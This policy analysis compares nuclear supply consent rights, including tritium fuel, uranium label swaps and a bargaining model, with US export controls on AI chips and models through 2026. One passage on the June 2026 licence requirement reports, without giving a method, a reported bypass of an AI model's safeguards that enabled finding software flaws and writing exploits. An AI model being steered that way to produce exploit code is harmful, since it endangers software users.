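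One minor case came closer to a request for permission. For a new plant in Ohio using its own American-designed centrifuges, USEC bought some foreign equipment that feeds uranium into the machines and removes it. Because the equipment carried a peaceful-use obligation, USEC planned a way to bypass it whenever the plant made fuel for tritium production, and showed GAO how this would work. A senior NNSA official said that the foreign government concerned, which GAO does not name, had agreed to the solution.

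The United States had thus cleared its plan with an ally because of some pipework at the edges of an otherwise American plant, even though the ally had no way to stop the plant from running.

### Keeping the fuel separate on paper

To determine which uranium it may use for tritium, the Energy Department relies on a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. About 420 companies and government bodies report to the system, which processes roughly a million records a year. It tracks 17 materials but records foreign obligations for only six of them. Tritium is one of the other 11, so in practice the department enforces the peaceful-use promise by choosing which fuel goes into the reactor.

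When a foreign partner ships nuclear material to the United States, it notifies the American government in advance and confirms the shipment afterwards. The database compares these notices with the American records. Each plant must check its own inventory against the database at least once a year, and American officials compare the national totals with the partner's.

The system also records the label swaps described earlier. The sender reports a swap within one business day and the receiver within ten, and automatic checks compare the two reports. In 2016 GAO tested the records of all 817 swaps since 2003 and found that the two reports nearly always matched. They gave different dates for five swaps, and two swaps involved uranium slightly above the 5 per cent enrichment limit for such exchanges.

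GAO was more concerned about the negative obligation balances. The Energy Department identified 17 plants that had carried them and attributed 11 of the cases to short reporting delays. One of those 11 plants had in fact carried its shortfall for 18 months, through three inventory checks, because it had attached too many obligations to its shipments. The department said nothing similar had happened since 2010, but GAO could not verify this from the data.

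Three of the 817 swaps served the weapons programme. In 2014 and 2015, three TVA fuel suppliers each made one swap to save unobligated uranium for Watts Bar 1. Officials expected one or two more each year.

In principle, a swap of this kind can allow uranium enriched in European centrifuges to be used in the tritium reactor, provided that an equal amount of unobligated uranium elsewhere takes on its obligations. For each tonne the programme gains, some power company has one tonne less that it can count as free of conditions, though critics may reasonably see the swap as a technicality.

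The swaps also suggest that the United States takes the obligation seriously, or at least wants other governments to see that it does. If it cared only about not depending on foreigners, it would gain nothing by relabelling uranium that stays where it is.

### How long the unobligated fuel will last

Just before the Paducah plant closed, the Energy Department used it to build up a reserve of enriched uranium. In 2012 the department gave depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment to an energy company, which paid USEC to enrich it again and agreed to sell most of the enriched uranium to TVA. The department expected this to provide up to 15 years of fuel for one reactor.

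The forecast has changed several times since. Under a draft plan from November 2013, the unobligated fuel would last until the mid-2030s. In its stockpile plan for fiscal year 2015, the Energy Department warned that the fuel could run out by the mid-2020s if TVA needed more than one reactor to make tritium. TVA might need another reactor partly because it had to limit the number of lithium rods, which had been leaking tritium into the cooling water faster than expected. In May 2014 the NNSA projected that the fuel would last through 2027. A 2015 review concluded that a second reactor would be necessary.

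In October 2015 the NNSA published a plan to stretch the supply until some time between 2038 and 2041. It had four parts:

- TVA would pay fuel companies to hold unobligated uranium in a separate account, so that nobody used it in the wrong reactor. This added about three years.
- TVA would arrange more label swaps when it found suitable uranium.
- The NNSA would dilute 10.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium to make reactor fuel.
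- It would also dilute a further quantity of highly enriched uranium.

The NNSA estimated the total cost at about $1.1 billion for fiscal years 2016 to 2025. When GAO checked in 2018, spending and progress were broadly in line with the plan.

Diluting highly enriched uranium is only a temporary solution, because the United States has made none since 1992 and the Navy needs what is left for its ships and submarines. Some of it is also off limits because the president pledged in 1994, independently of any foreign supplier's restrictions, that 174 tons of surplus material would never again be used for any military purpose, including tritium production.

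### Alternatives to a new plant

The simplest solution would be to buy enriched uranium from Urenco. In 2014, GAO recommended that the agencies either reaffirm the ban on obligated fuel or study alternatives, because the ample supplies assumed in 1998 no longer existed. The Energy Department neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

By 2018 the NNSA had listed three ways of using foreign technology or fuel for tritium:

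- It could simply use Urenco's uranium.
- It could load the reactor with a mixture of obligated and unobligated fuel, in proportion to how much of the reactor's work went into electricity and how much into tritium.
- It could ask the other governments to renegotiate their agreements.

The mixture would resemble the proportionality rule governments already use to track obligated uranium. But it would be hard to defend on the broad reading of Article III, because neutrons from all the fuel would help make the tritium.

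NNSA and State Department officials told GAO that longstanding policy would probably rule out all three. The NNSA also had no plans to seek low-enriched uranium from Britain under the two countries' defence agreement, or to reprocess used American fuel. It preferred to build an American enrichment plant.

### The search for an American enrichment plant

USEC had spent $2.5 billion developing centrifuges for its Ohio plant. It came out of bankruptcy in September 2014 as Centrus Energy. A year later the Energy Department stopped paying for the demonstration at the plant, and Centrus began to dismantle the project.

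The NNSA approved a formal statement of its need for unobligated enriched uranium in October 2016, and in December the Energy Department authorised the first stage of planning. The two leading candidates, according to World Nuclear News' *Future US enrichment needs require clarification*, were Centrus's large centrifuge, which had already been demonstrated in Ohio, and a smaller machine that the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory was developing in Tennessee. The NNSA aimed to finish comparing its options by the end of 2019.

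GAO judged the early cost estimates for both centrifuges unreliable. They covered only a plant big enough to make fuel for tritium production, although the NNSA seemed to want one that could later be expanded to make highly enriched uranium for the Navy. The NNSA also lacked the data behind Centrus's estimate for the large centrifuge. The agency said Centrus had refused to share them for commercial reasons, while Centrus said the NNSA had turned down its offer of updated figures. GAO also thought the NNSA's statement of need favoured a new enrichment plant from the start and left out a technology that might make tritium without enriched uranium.

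Centrus has since returned to enrichment, mainly for civilian customers. In 2019 it won an Energy Department contract to build a small set of centrifuges in Ohio. These enrich uranium to between 5 and 20 per cent, as many new reactor designs require. In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to Centrus, the American company General Matter and a subsidiary of France's Orano to expand enrichment in the United States. The aim was to supply power reactors as American law phases out Russian imports.

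Centrus signed its contract on 30 June 2026. It must install commercial-scale capacity and deliver one tonne of the higher-enriched uranium by March 2032, according to Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*. The Department of Energy may buy up to ten tonnes more for $170 million. Centrus will own the new capacity once it has met its obligations.

This commercial contract does not provide for a defence plant, but the centrifuges are American, so they could enrich uranium without adding a foreign obligation. Centrus Energy said in *Centrus Awarded $900 Million to Expand Uranium Enrichment in Ohio* (2026) that its wider expansion would also serve national security needs. To make fuel for Watts Bar 1, Centrus would still need uranium that carried no obligation from the mine or conversion plant. It expects its first new capacity in 2029, nine years before the earliest date when the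 NNSA's 2015 plan expected unobligated fuel to run out.

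## Why consent rights usually bind the dependent partner

A state might hold a consent right because it is larger, richer or better armed than its partner, or because it sells something the partner can't easily get elsewhere. Both explanations predict that the United States will hold the right when it sells reactors or fuel. They predict different holders when Canada or Australia sells uranium, or when three European governments let Urenco take its centrifuges to New Mexico.

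The table sets out the main cases. "Alternatives" means what the bound party could have bought elsewhere when it accepted the terms.

| Holder | Bound party | Larger power | Bound party's alternatives | Form of control | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | Holder | Few; it relied on American enrichment | Case by case, then 30-year advance consent | Japan had 48 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2017 |
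| United States | Euratom | Holder | Many; French and Urenco enrichment | Retransfers only until 1996, then near-irrevocable advance consent to reprocess | European plants kept reprocessing |
| United States | India | Holder | Few before the 2008 exemption, several after it | Advance consent for two dedicated plants | Apparently unused |
| United States | South Korea | Holder | Limited; its reactor design derives from an American one | Written consent to enrich; some advance consent for used fuel | No enrichment approved by September 2026 |
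| United States | United Arab Emirates | Holder | Korean reactors, but with American components | Outright ban | No enrichment or reprocessing |
| United States | Saudi Arabia | Holder | Several for reactors, none evident for an enrichment plant | Written consent to enrich, after a study | Signed in July 2026 |
| Canada | Euratom | Bound party | Few; uranium was scarce in 1977 | Consent required, then advance consent from 1981 | Euratom accepted after a year without deliveries |
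| Australia | United States | Bound party | Several other uranium sellers | Consent required to reprocess; advance consent for most retransfers | No documented refusal |
| Australia | China | Bound party | Several other uranium sellers | Consent required to reprocess | Apparently no consent given |
| Australia (laser enrichment) | United States | Bound party | Other enrichment methods | Peaceful-use obligation that covers tritium | Not in commercial use 15 years later |
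| Britain, Germany, Netherlands | United States | Bound party | An old American plant, which closed in 2013 | Peaceful-use obligation, no consent right | Washington keeps Urenco's uranium out of its tritium reactor |

### Who sets the conditions, and how strict they are

In each of the last five rows, the supplier is the smaller power but still obtained conditions from the larger one, so general power can't explain those conditions.

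Part of the pattern is true almost by definition, because a condition on goods binds whoever receives them. But that doesn't explain why the larger states signed at all. If overall power decided the terms, the United States and China would buy Australian uranium without conditions, as the European Community tried to do with Canada's.

Australia and the United States are a cleaner test, because each holds rights over the other. Australia needed American permission to send its research reactor's used fuel to France, and the United States needs Australian permission to reprocess Australian uranium or pass it on. The balance of power is the same in both cases, and only the direction of supply differs.

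Control of supply also helps explain how strict the terms are. Canada, whose uranium Euratom could not easily replace, won a real but brief veto over European reprocessing. The United States, which sold enrichment that Europeans could increasingly buy at home, never won one. Resolve also explains part of the difference, since only Canada stopped deliveries to get its terms.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain every row of the table. The Emirates bought their reactors from South Korea and still accepted the strictest terms of all, and American buyers accept Australia's conditions even though they could buy elsewhere. In both cases the buyer gave up very little by accepting the conditions.

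### A simple bargaining condition

A small model shows how cost and scarcity combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't estimate what any government actually gained or lost. A recipient accepts a consent clause when

V − pL > A

Here V is the value of the supply to the recipient, p is the chance that the holder refuses a later request, L is the loss from a refusal, and A is the value of the recipient's best alternative, such as another supplier or energy source.

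Suppose the supply is worth 100 to the recipient, a refusal would reduce that value by 60, and the recipient sees a one-in-four chance of refusal. With a consent clause, the deal is worth 100 − 0.25 × 60 = 85. A recipient with no second supplier might have an alternative worth 20, so it signs. It would sign even if refusal were certain, because the deal would then be worth 40. A recipient with several suppliers might have an alternative worth 90, so it turns the clause down.

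| Recipient's position | Chance of refusal | Cost of refusal | Deal with the clause | Best alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second supplier | 25% | 60 | 85 | 20 | Accepts |
| Several suppliers | 25% | 60 | 85 | 90 | Refuses |
| Several suppliers, advance consent | 5% | 60 | 97 | 90 | Accepts |
| Several suppliers, no plans to enrich or reprocess, outright ban | 100% | 5 | 95 | 90 | Accepts |
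| Several suppliers, all asking for the same clause | 25% | 60 | 85 | 75 | Accepts |

The recipient with several suppliers will sign only if the chance of refusal is below (100 − 90) ÷ 60, or about 17 per cent. Advance consent lowers that chance, which is roughly how Euratom came to accept an American consent right over reprocessing. Euratom had large plants to protect and could buy enrichment elsewhere, so it held out for terms that made refusal very unlikely.

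The Emirates resemble the fourth row. A ban makes refusal certain, but a country with no enrichment industry and no plans for one gives up little by accepting it. A country that wants to keep the option open, as Saudi Arabia does, gives up more. American utilities that use Australian uranium are in a similar position to the Emirates. Nobody reprocesses their used fuel, so an Australian veto over reprocessing has almost no effect on them.

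In the last row, every supplier asks for the same clause. Buying elsewhere then carries the same expected loss of 15, so its value falls from 90 to 75. The recipient signs even though it has many sellers to choose from. Common rules among suppliers can therefore have the same effect as a monopoly, as long as every supplier follows them.

The condition covers only the recipient's decision. The supplier must also prefer losing the sale to selling without the clause, or the recipient can refuse the clause and still get the sale. Canada met this second condition in 1977, but the United States, which risked losing enrichment contracts in Europe, did not. A supplier may also settle for less than it could get, as Carter did over Tokai.

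### Leverage declines after delivery

A recipient signs before the goods arrive, when it has most to lose. At the outset, the recipient with no second supplier would lose 100 − 20 = 80 if the supply were cut off and 60 if it obeyed a refusal, so it obeys. Once three-quarters of the supply has arrived, it would lose only about a quarter as much from a cut-off, or 20, but still 60 from obeying. Its only remaining reasons to obey are the legal and political consequences of breaking a treaty and the chance that the supplier will demand its material back.

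A consent right lets the supplier turn its temporary advantage before delivery into a permanent legal claim, but the claim gets harder to enforce as the supplier has less left to deliver. The United States was in this position with Europe's existing stock of American-obligated plutonium.

### Trade and dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early account of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that any government can interrupt its own imports and exports, and that this gives it influence over a partner that gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. Hirschman studied how far the large trading nations directed their trade towards small countries, because the same volume of trade matters more to the small partner than to the large one.

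The idea of a hard-to-replace partner fits the nuclear cases well. The relevant dependence is on a particular product at a particular time, rather than on total trade. Australia and Canada need the American market far more than the United States needs theirs, so judged by total trade, neither should be able to set terms for Washington. But a power company that needs uranium can't use other Australian exports instead.

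*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A state is sensitive if an interruption hurts it before it has had time to adjust, and vulnerable if the interruption still hurts after it has adjusted as best it can. Nye was one of the American officials who wrote the options paper on Japan's Tokai plant that same year.

Euratom was vulnerable to a loss of Canadian uranium in 1977 because it had no good substitute. In 1996 it was at most sensitive to a loss of American enrichment, since its utilities could have bought from French or Urenco plants if the gap in shipments had lasted. This difference explains why a threat to stop supply can be painful without producing much of a concession.

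Farrell and Newman (2019), who criticize liberal scholars in this tradition, note that these scholars also stress that dependence often runs both ways. In the Tokai dispute, the United States needed Japan as an ally, which limited how hard Carter could use Japan's dependence on American fuel.

### Networks and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman treat bilateral dependence as one of three sources of power. The second is market power, which comes from the size of a country's economy, and the third is the shape of global networks. Companies send money, data and goods through a few heavily connected hubs because doing so is efficient. Each new user has a reason to join the hub that others already use, and it is hard to leave unless others do too, so the pattern reinforces itself. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon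 effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the general condition as a state using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman argue that, besides control of the hub, the government needs legal authority over the organisations that run the hub and domestic institutions that let it give those organisations orders.

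A comparison of two networks shows that a country's power over a network depends on more than its size. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut others off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring companies to cut other countries off.

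Uranium fits this theory poorly. Farrell and Newman themselves say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure. Mines in several countries sell uranium, and a buyer can switch from Australia to Kazakhstan without persuading anyone else to switch. Bilateral dependence explains Canada's success in 1977 and Australia's failure to change French policy in the 1980s without reference to hubs.

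Reactor technology is a better fit. The reactors South Korea sold to the Emirates used an American design and American components that South Korea couldn't easily replace, which gave the United States leverage over the sale. The United States had similar leverage over European reprocessors through its rights over their Japanese customers' fuel.

Institutions also matter in the theory. American law authorizes officials to refuse an export or a later request, and Australia and Canada built comparable systems. But the United States could not tell which European plant held its plutonium, so it had little of the panopticon's informational advantage even where it held a veto.

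### Protection and hierarchy

David Lake has developed the most systematic version of the argument from general power. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) argues that some states have authority over others, contrary to the usual view. A dominant state provides order, including protection against attack, and in return subordinate states comply with its commands and regard them as legitimate. He treats hierarchy as a matter of degree, which increases with the number of a partner's actions that the dominant state can regulate.

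A consent right looks like another item on that list, since it lets one state regulate another's reprocessing. Lake also expects the subordinate state to get something in return. *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007) found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence. They appear to trade some sovereignty for protection. Lake's later work finds that these states are more open to trade and more likely to follow the dominant state into war, and that the dominant state is more likely to help them in a crisis.

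South Korea's cancelled reprocessing plant is the case that best fits Lake's account. The United States got South Korea to cancel the plant without a consent right, partly by putting American military protection of the country in question. Neither the price of uranium nor the number of enrichment plants would explain that.

Lake's idea of an exchange also helps explain Tarapur. He argues that authority lasts only if both sides keep their part of the bargain. After the United States stopped supplying the station in 1980, some Indians held that their own obligations had lapsed as well.

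But hierarchy predicts the wrong holder of consent rights in the cases that matter most here. According to G. John Ikenberry's review of *Hierarchy in International Relations*, Lake measures American dominance by such things as military bases, exchange-rate links and trade dependence. Australia and Canada rely on American protection, and so did the European members of Euratom. If protection determined who needs whose consent, Australia and Canada would not hold consent rights over the United States, and Euratom would have given way to Washington much sooner than it did.

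Lake could reply that hierarchy is always partial and that uranium sales fall outside American authority. That is a fair answer, but it makes his theory hard to test on nuclear agreements, because any case that doesn't fit can be put outside the hierarchy. The theory explains why allies tolerate American demands better than it predicts which demands will succeed.

### How general power affects supply

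Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) suggests a way to combine the two explanations. Gheorghe argues that when suppliers compete without a cartel to restrain them, buyers can play them off against each other and get sensitive technology more easily. The great powers try to limit such transfers, and their success depends on how power is distributed among them and how intense their rivalry is.

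In the model, a powerful state can lower A, the value of the recipient's best alternative. The United States did this when it organised other exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it raised A for India when it persuaded the group to grant India an exemption. Australia could not have done either. It can attach conditions to its own uranium, but it has no comparable means of making Kazakhstan or Namibia do the same.

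General power therefore matters mostly because it changes the buyer's choices. It does not seem to let a large buyer avoid a small seller's conditions when the buyer wants the goods and the conditions are easy to accept. Gheorghe's argument also suggests that American leverage will weaken if Russia and China compete harder than they have so far.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) gives another reason for suppliers to ask for less than they could get. Governments often provide civilian nuclear help for strategic purposes, such as strengthening an ally or an enemy of a rival. Bush's agreement with India is an example. A supplier that wants the partnership more than the sale can't easily insist on a veto. Fuhrmann also finds that civilian help makes recipients more likely to seek weapons, so suppliers have a strong reason to want controls, even though they may bargain them away.

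### Laws, treaty classes and records

The United States had a stronger market position before Urenco existed, yet it asked Euratom for much less then than it did after the 1978 Act. Control of supply therefore doesn't determine what a seller wants, though it may determine what the seller can get.

A legislature can also make the demand harder to bargain away by forbidding sales without the clause, because negotiators can then truthfully tell the buyer that they have no authority to drop it. The effect depends on how easily the government can get around the law. Presidents kept granting yearly waivers, so Euratom could give the 1978 Act's threat little weight until the 1960 agreement was about to expire.

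Domestic law also secures consent rights only when partners want what the country supplies. Congress could order American officials to demand new terms from Euratom, but it could not make Euratom accept them. Australia can require every buyer to sign a treaty first because buyers want its uranium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states explains other differences, such as the unequal safeguards in the otherwise reciprocal US–Japan agreement. It also made it easier for Washington to approve reprocessing in Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons.

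But the treaty contains no consent rights, and its division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states doesn't determine who holds them. Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, holds consent rights over the United States and China, which are both nuclear-weapon states. India never joined the treaty and so belongs to neither class, yet it accepted American conditions.

Nuclear material also suits consent rights because governments can account for it. Safeguards already require operators to weigh and record uranium and plutonium, so recording the foreign supplier as well adds relatively little work. A supplier's right to approve reprocessing is weaker when records are too thin for an auditor to determine how many kilograms it covers.

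Know-how is even harder to control after a sale. Nobody can count it, and an engineer who has learned how a centrifuge works can't give the knowledge back. This may be one reason the United States has been more willing to approve work in other countries' plants than to supply the technology. Good records make a consent right workable, but they don't determine which government holds it, since the same accounting system serves both large and small sellers.

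### A small sample, and the deals nobody signed

Eleven rows are too few for any statistical test, and the cases are not independent. Six have the same supplier under much the same law. The recipients watched each other, as South Korea watched Japan, and suppliers borrowed each other's terms, as Australia did when it tied its consent for India to the American arrangement. Changes in American policy, such as Reagan's in 1982, affected several rows at once.

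Canada's agreement with Euratom shows that the larger power does not always hold the consent right. The evidence that better alternatives bring looser terms is weaker. It comes mainly from comparing Japan with Euratom, and Canada with the United States. Other differences between those cases, such as Euratom's two nuclear-armed members, could explain part of the result.

The table also leaves out failed negotiations. A country that found the American terms unacceptable may have bought from Russia or gone without nuclear power, and it would not appear in the table. Saudi Arabia would have been missing for more than a decade, while it refused to give up enrichment, and India from 1993, when its Tarapur agreement expired, until 2008. The table therefore makes recipients look more willing to accept consent rights than they are.

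Nicholas Miller found a related problem in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Countries that depend heavily on the United States tend not to start weapons programmes, because they expect sanctions. The countries that do start programmes and face sanctions are less dependent, and sanctions work badly on them. Anyone who looked only at imposed sanctions would conclude that they rarely work. The lack of documented Australian refusals could mislead in the same way, if customers never request what they expect Australia to turn down.

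Some of the missing cases would probably support the argument from supply, especially if the countries that walked away mostly had other sellers. A great power's refusal to grant a veto to a small supplier that controlled something irreplaceable would be evidence against it. None of the negotiations described here ended in such a refusal, but one might leave no public record.

Some small suppliers hold no consent rights. The public record doesn't show whether Uzbekistan or Namibia, whose uranium reached the United States without obligations, ever asked for any. Australia and Canada wanted these rights enough to write them into treaties and set up offices to track the material, and Canada went without sales for a year to get them.

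## Who holds consent rights over AI compute now

American officials decide which countries may buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Since November 2026 they have also claimed a say over which customers foreign data centres may serve, even with chips the data centres already own. No allied government is publicly known to hold a similar right over chips in the United States, although American chip companies rely on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Japanese materials and Korean memory.

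### How American rules follow a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export rules. They cover exports of chips from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change a chip's user or use within a foreign country. Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

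Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, and many of those chips never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings them under American law anyway. It covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with essential equipment derived from American technology. Every leading chip factory uses such equipment, so a processor that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips.

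A re-export licence works much like American consent to a nuclear retransfer, because in both cases the owner needs the US government's approval before passing the goods on. But while a Section 123 agreement is negotiated between two governments, American officials can write, reinterpret or repeal an export rule on their own. Export rules also bind companies directly.

The foreign direct product rule resembles the American claim over plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor, which applies even if the uranium came from elsewhere. Countries accept that claim in an agreement before the reactor arrives, but the United States did not need Taiwan's agreement to apply the rule to factories there.

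### From country tiers to single deals

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which applied worldwide. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the framework gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips, nearly shut out countries under American arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) under export control for the first time.

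The top tier included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the four places the American chip industry depends on most. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, even though both are NATO allies. This fits the nuclear pattern, in which control of supply matters more than alliance, though officials may also have trusted the first group to police its own exports better.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

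The administration then negotiated large sales one at a time. In May 2025 it backed a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as their own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. These deals were closer to a Section 123 agreement than the tiers had been, because the buyers' governments bargained over the terms, but Congress had no 60-day review.

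A July 2025 executive order also created an export programme for American AI. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and federal agencies help with financing. The packages must still comply with export controls, so a country that buys one gains no right to continued supply.

Early in 2026, officials drafted rules that would have made the largest chip orders depend on investment in the United States or on security guarantees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, lists no such requirement. The US government can still ask for investment in individual deals, as it did with the Emirates.

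### The rules in force since November 2026

The November rule formally repealed the diffusion framework and removed its control on model weights. Before that rule, American law already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries requiring licences, because officials saw a risk that chips sent there would be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between pre-approved companies.

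Most American allies are in neither group, so their companies can buy chips for their own use without a licence. But under the new rule, a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs American permission to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

The rule sets this amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of the newer GB200. Linked sites count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

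The table applies these rules to a German company that owns H100s.

| What happens | American permission under these rules |
|---|---|
| The company buys the chips for German customers | Not needed |
| It sells some of them to a Malaysian company | Needed |
| It rents the power of 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Needed |
| It rents the power of 500 chips to a Chinese company | Not needed, unless that company uses more than half of the data centre |
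| An American data centre rents the power of 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Outside the November rule |

The third row is the closest parallel to nuclear consent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, much as used fuel needs consent before reprocessing.

The rule also covers chips that companies bought before it existed. A foreign data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or it will face export restrictions. The European Commission had refused a similar American claim over plutonium already in Europe, but the United States did not need the Commission's agreement to apply the rule to chips.

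Officials also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, shipping advanced chips "for" a Chinese company has required a licence. Many data centres in South East Asia took this to mean that they could own the chips and rent out their computing power. BIS now says the rule always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the main user, and it tells violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers such claims contestable. A treaty partner could ask for consultations over a disputed reading, but a data centre in Malaysia can only comment on the rule, challenge it in an American court or comply.

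Enforcement depends mainly on control of future supply. Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, and a data centre operator that won't identify its customers is presumed to be breaking the rule unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. A country that expects to buy a new generation of chips every year or two has good reason to take that threat seriously, and more reason than a utility whose reactor will run for decades.

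### The June 2026 licence requirement

The November rule covers chips outside the United States. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department restricted what foreigners could do with models running inside the country.

On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic, an American AI company, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

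The concern was reportedly a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two stated legal grounds. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services, which names countries such as China and Russia.

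Neither ground obviously supports a worldwide licence requirement. The department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable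 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Allied governments had no formal part in setting these terms.

The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how few limits applied when the United States cut off European users of two AI models. That took only a letter from a cabinet secretary to one company, whereas the United States could suspend its consent to European reprocessing only in a grave emergency and by a decision of the president. The secretary's department can send such letters again, because the repeal of the control on model weights did not change the laws the department relied on in June.

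### How allied governments responded

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the European Commission was assessing the effects and said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. His minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, called for investment so that Europe would not depend on technology that others control.

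Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals piloting it (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wanted France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had treated nuclear power (Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*).

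Most of these politicians wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe could not compete with the best American ones. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Of these proposals, only his used something Europe could withhold. In late August 2025 President Trump had already threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips if the European Union penalised American companies, so a European trade threat could well provoke one in return.

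### Dutch lithography

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Exporting one requires authorisation under European and Dutch law. The Netherlands has never allowed one to be exported to China, and in 2019, under American pressure, it let the licence for a Chinese order lapse. It has since placed some older lithography machines under national export controls.

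A general EU authorisation covers most controlled goods going to the United States, so ASML does not normally need separate approval for each sale there. The authorisation amounts to broad advance consent. To stop a sale to Intel, the Dutch government would probably need a change to the EU authorisation or a separate national-security ground.

ASML's machines also contain American parts. The company makes their light sources in San Diego, so Washington could hold up production in return. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls, but the United States could withdraw that exemption.

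ASML took about two decades to bring EUV lithography from research to mass production, and its Japanese rivals gave up. A competitor starting now could learn from ASML's work but might still need about ten years. Under a Dutch embargo, machines already installed would keep running as long as spare parts lasted. Many of them are in Taiwan, so an embargo meant to affect American AI companies would hit Taiwanese factories first.

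### Taiwanese fabrication

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips that American companies design. Taiwan's government can require permits for strategic goods under its trade law, and in 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. That September it also announced limits on chip exports to South Africa over the status of Taiwan's office there, but suspended them within days.

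A similar step against the United States would be far riskier for Taiwan, which relies on American arms and support against China and whose factories use American machines and software. The November rule gives Washington some control over whose designs those factories may make. A foundry needs an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips if their designer is not on an approved or authorised list. Israeli designers can't qualify for the authorised list because of where they are headquartered, so they must get individual approval.

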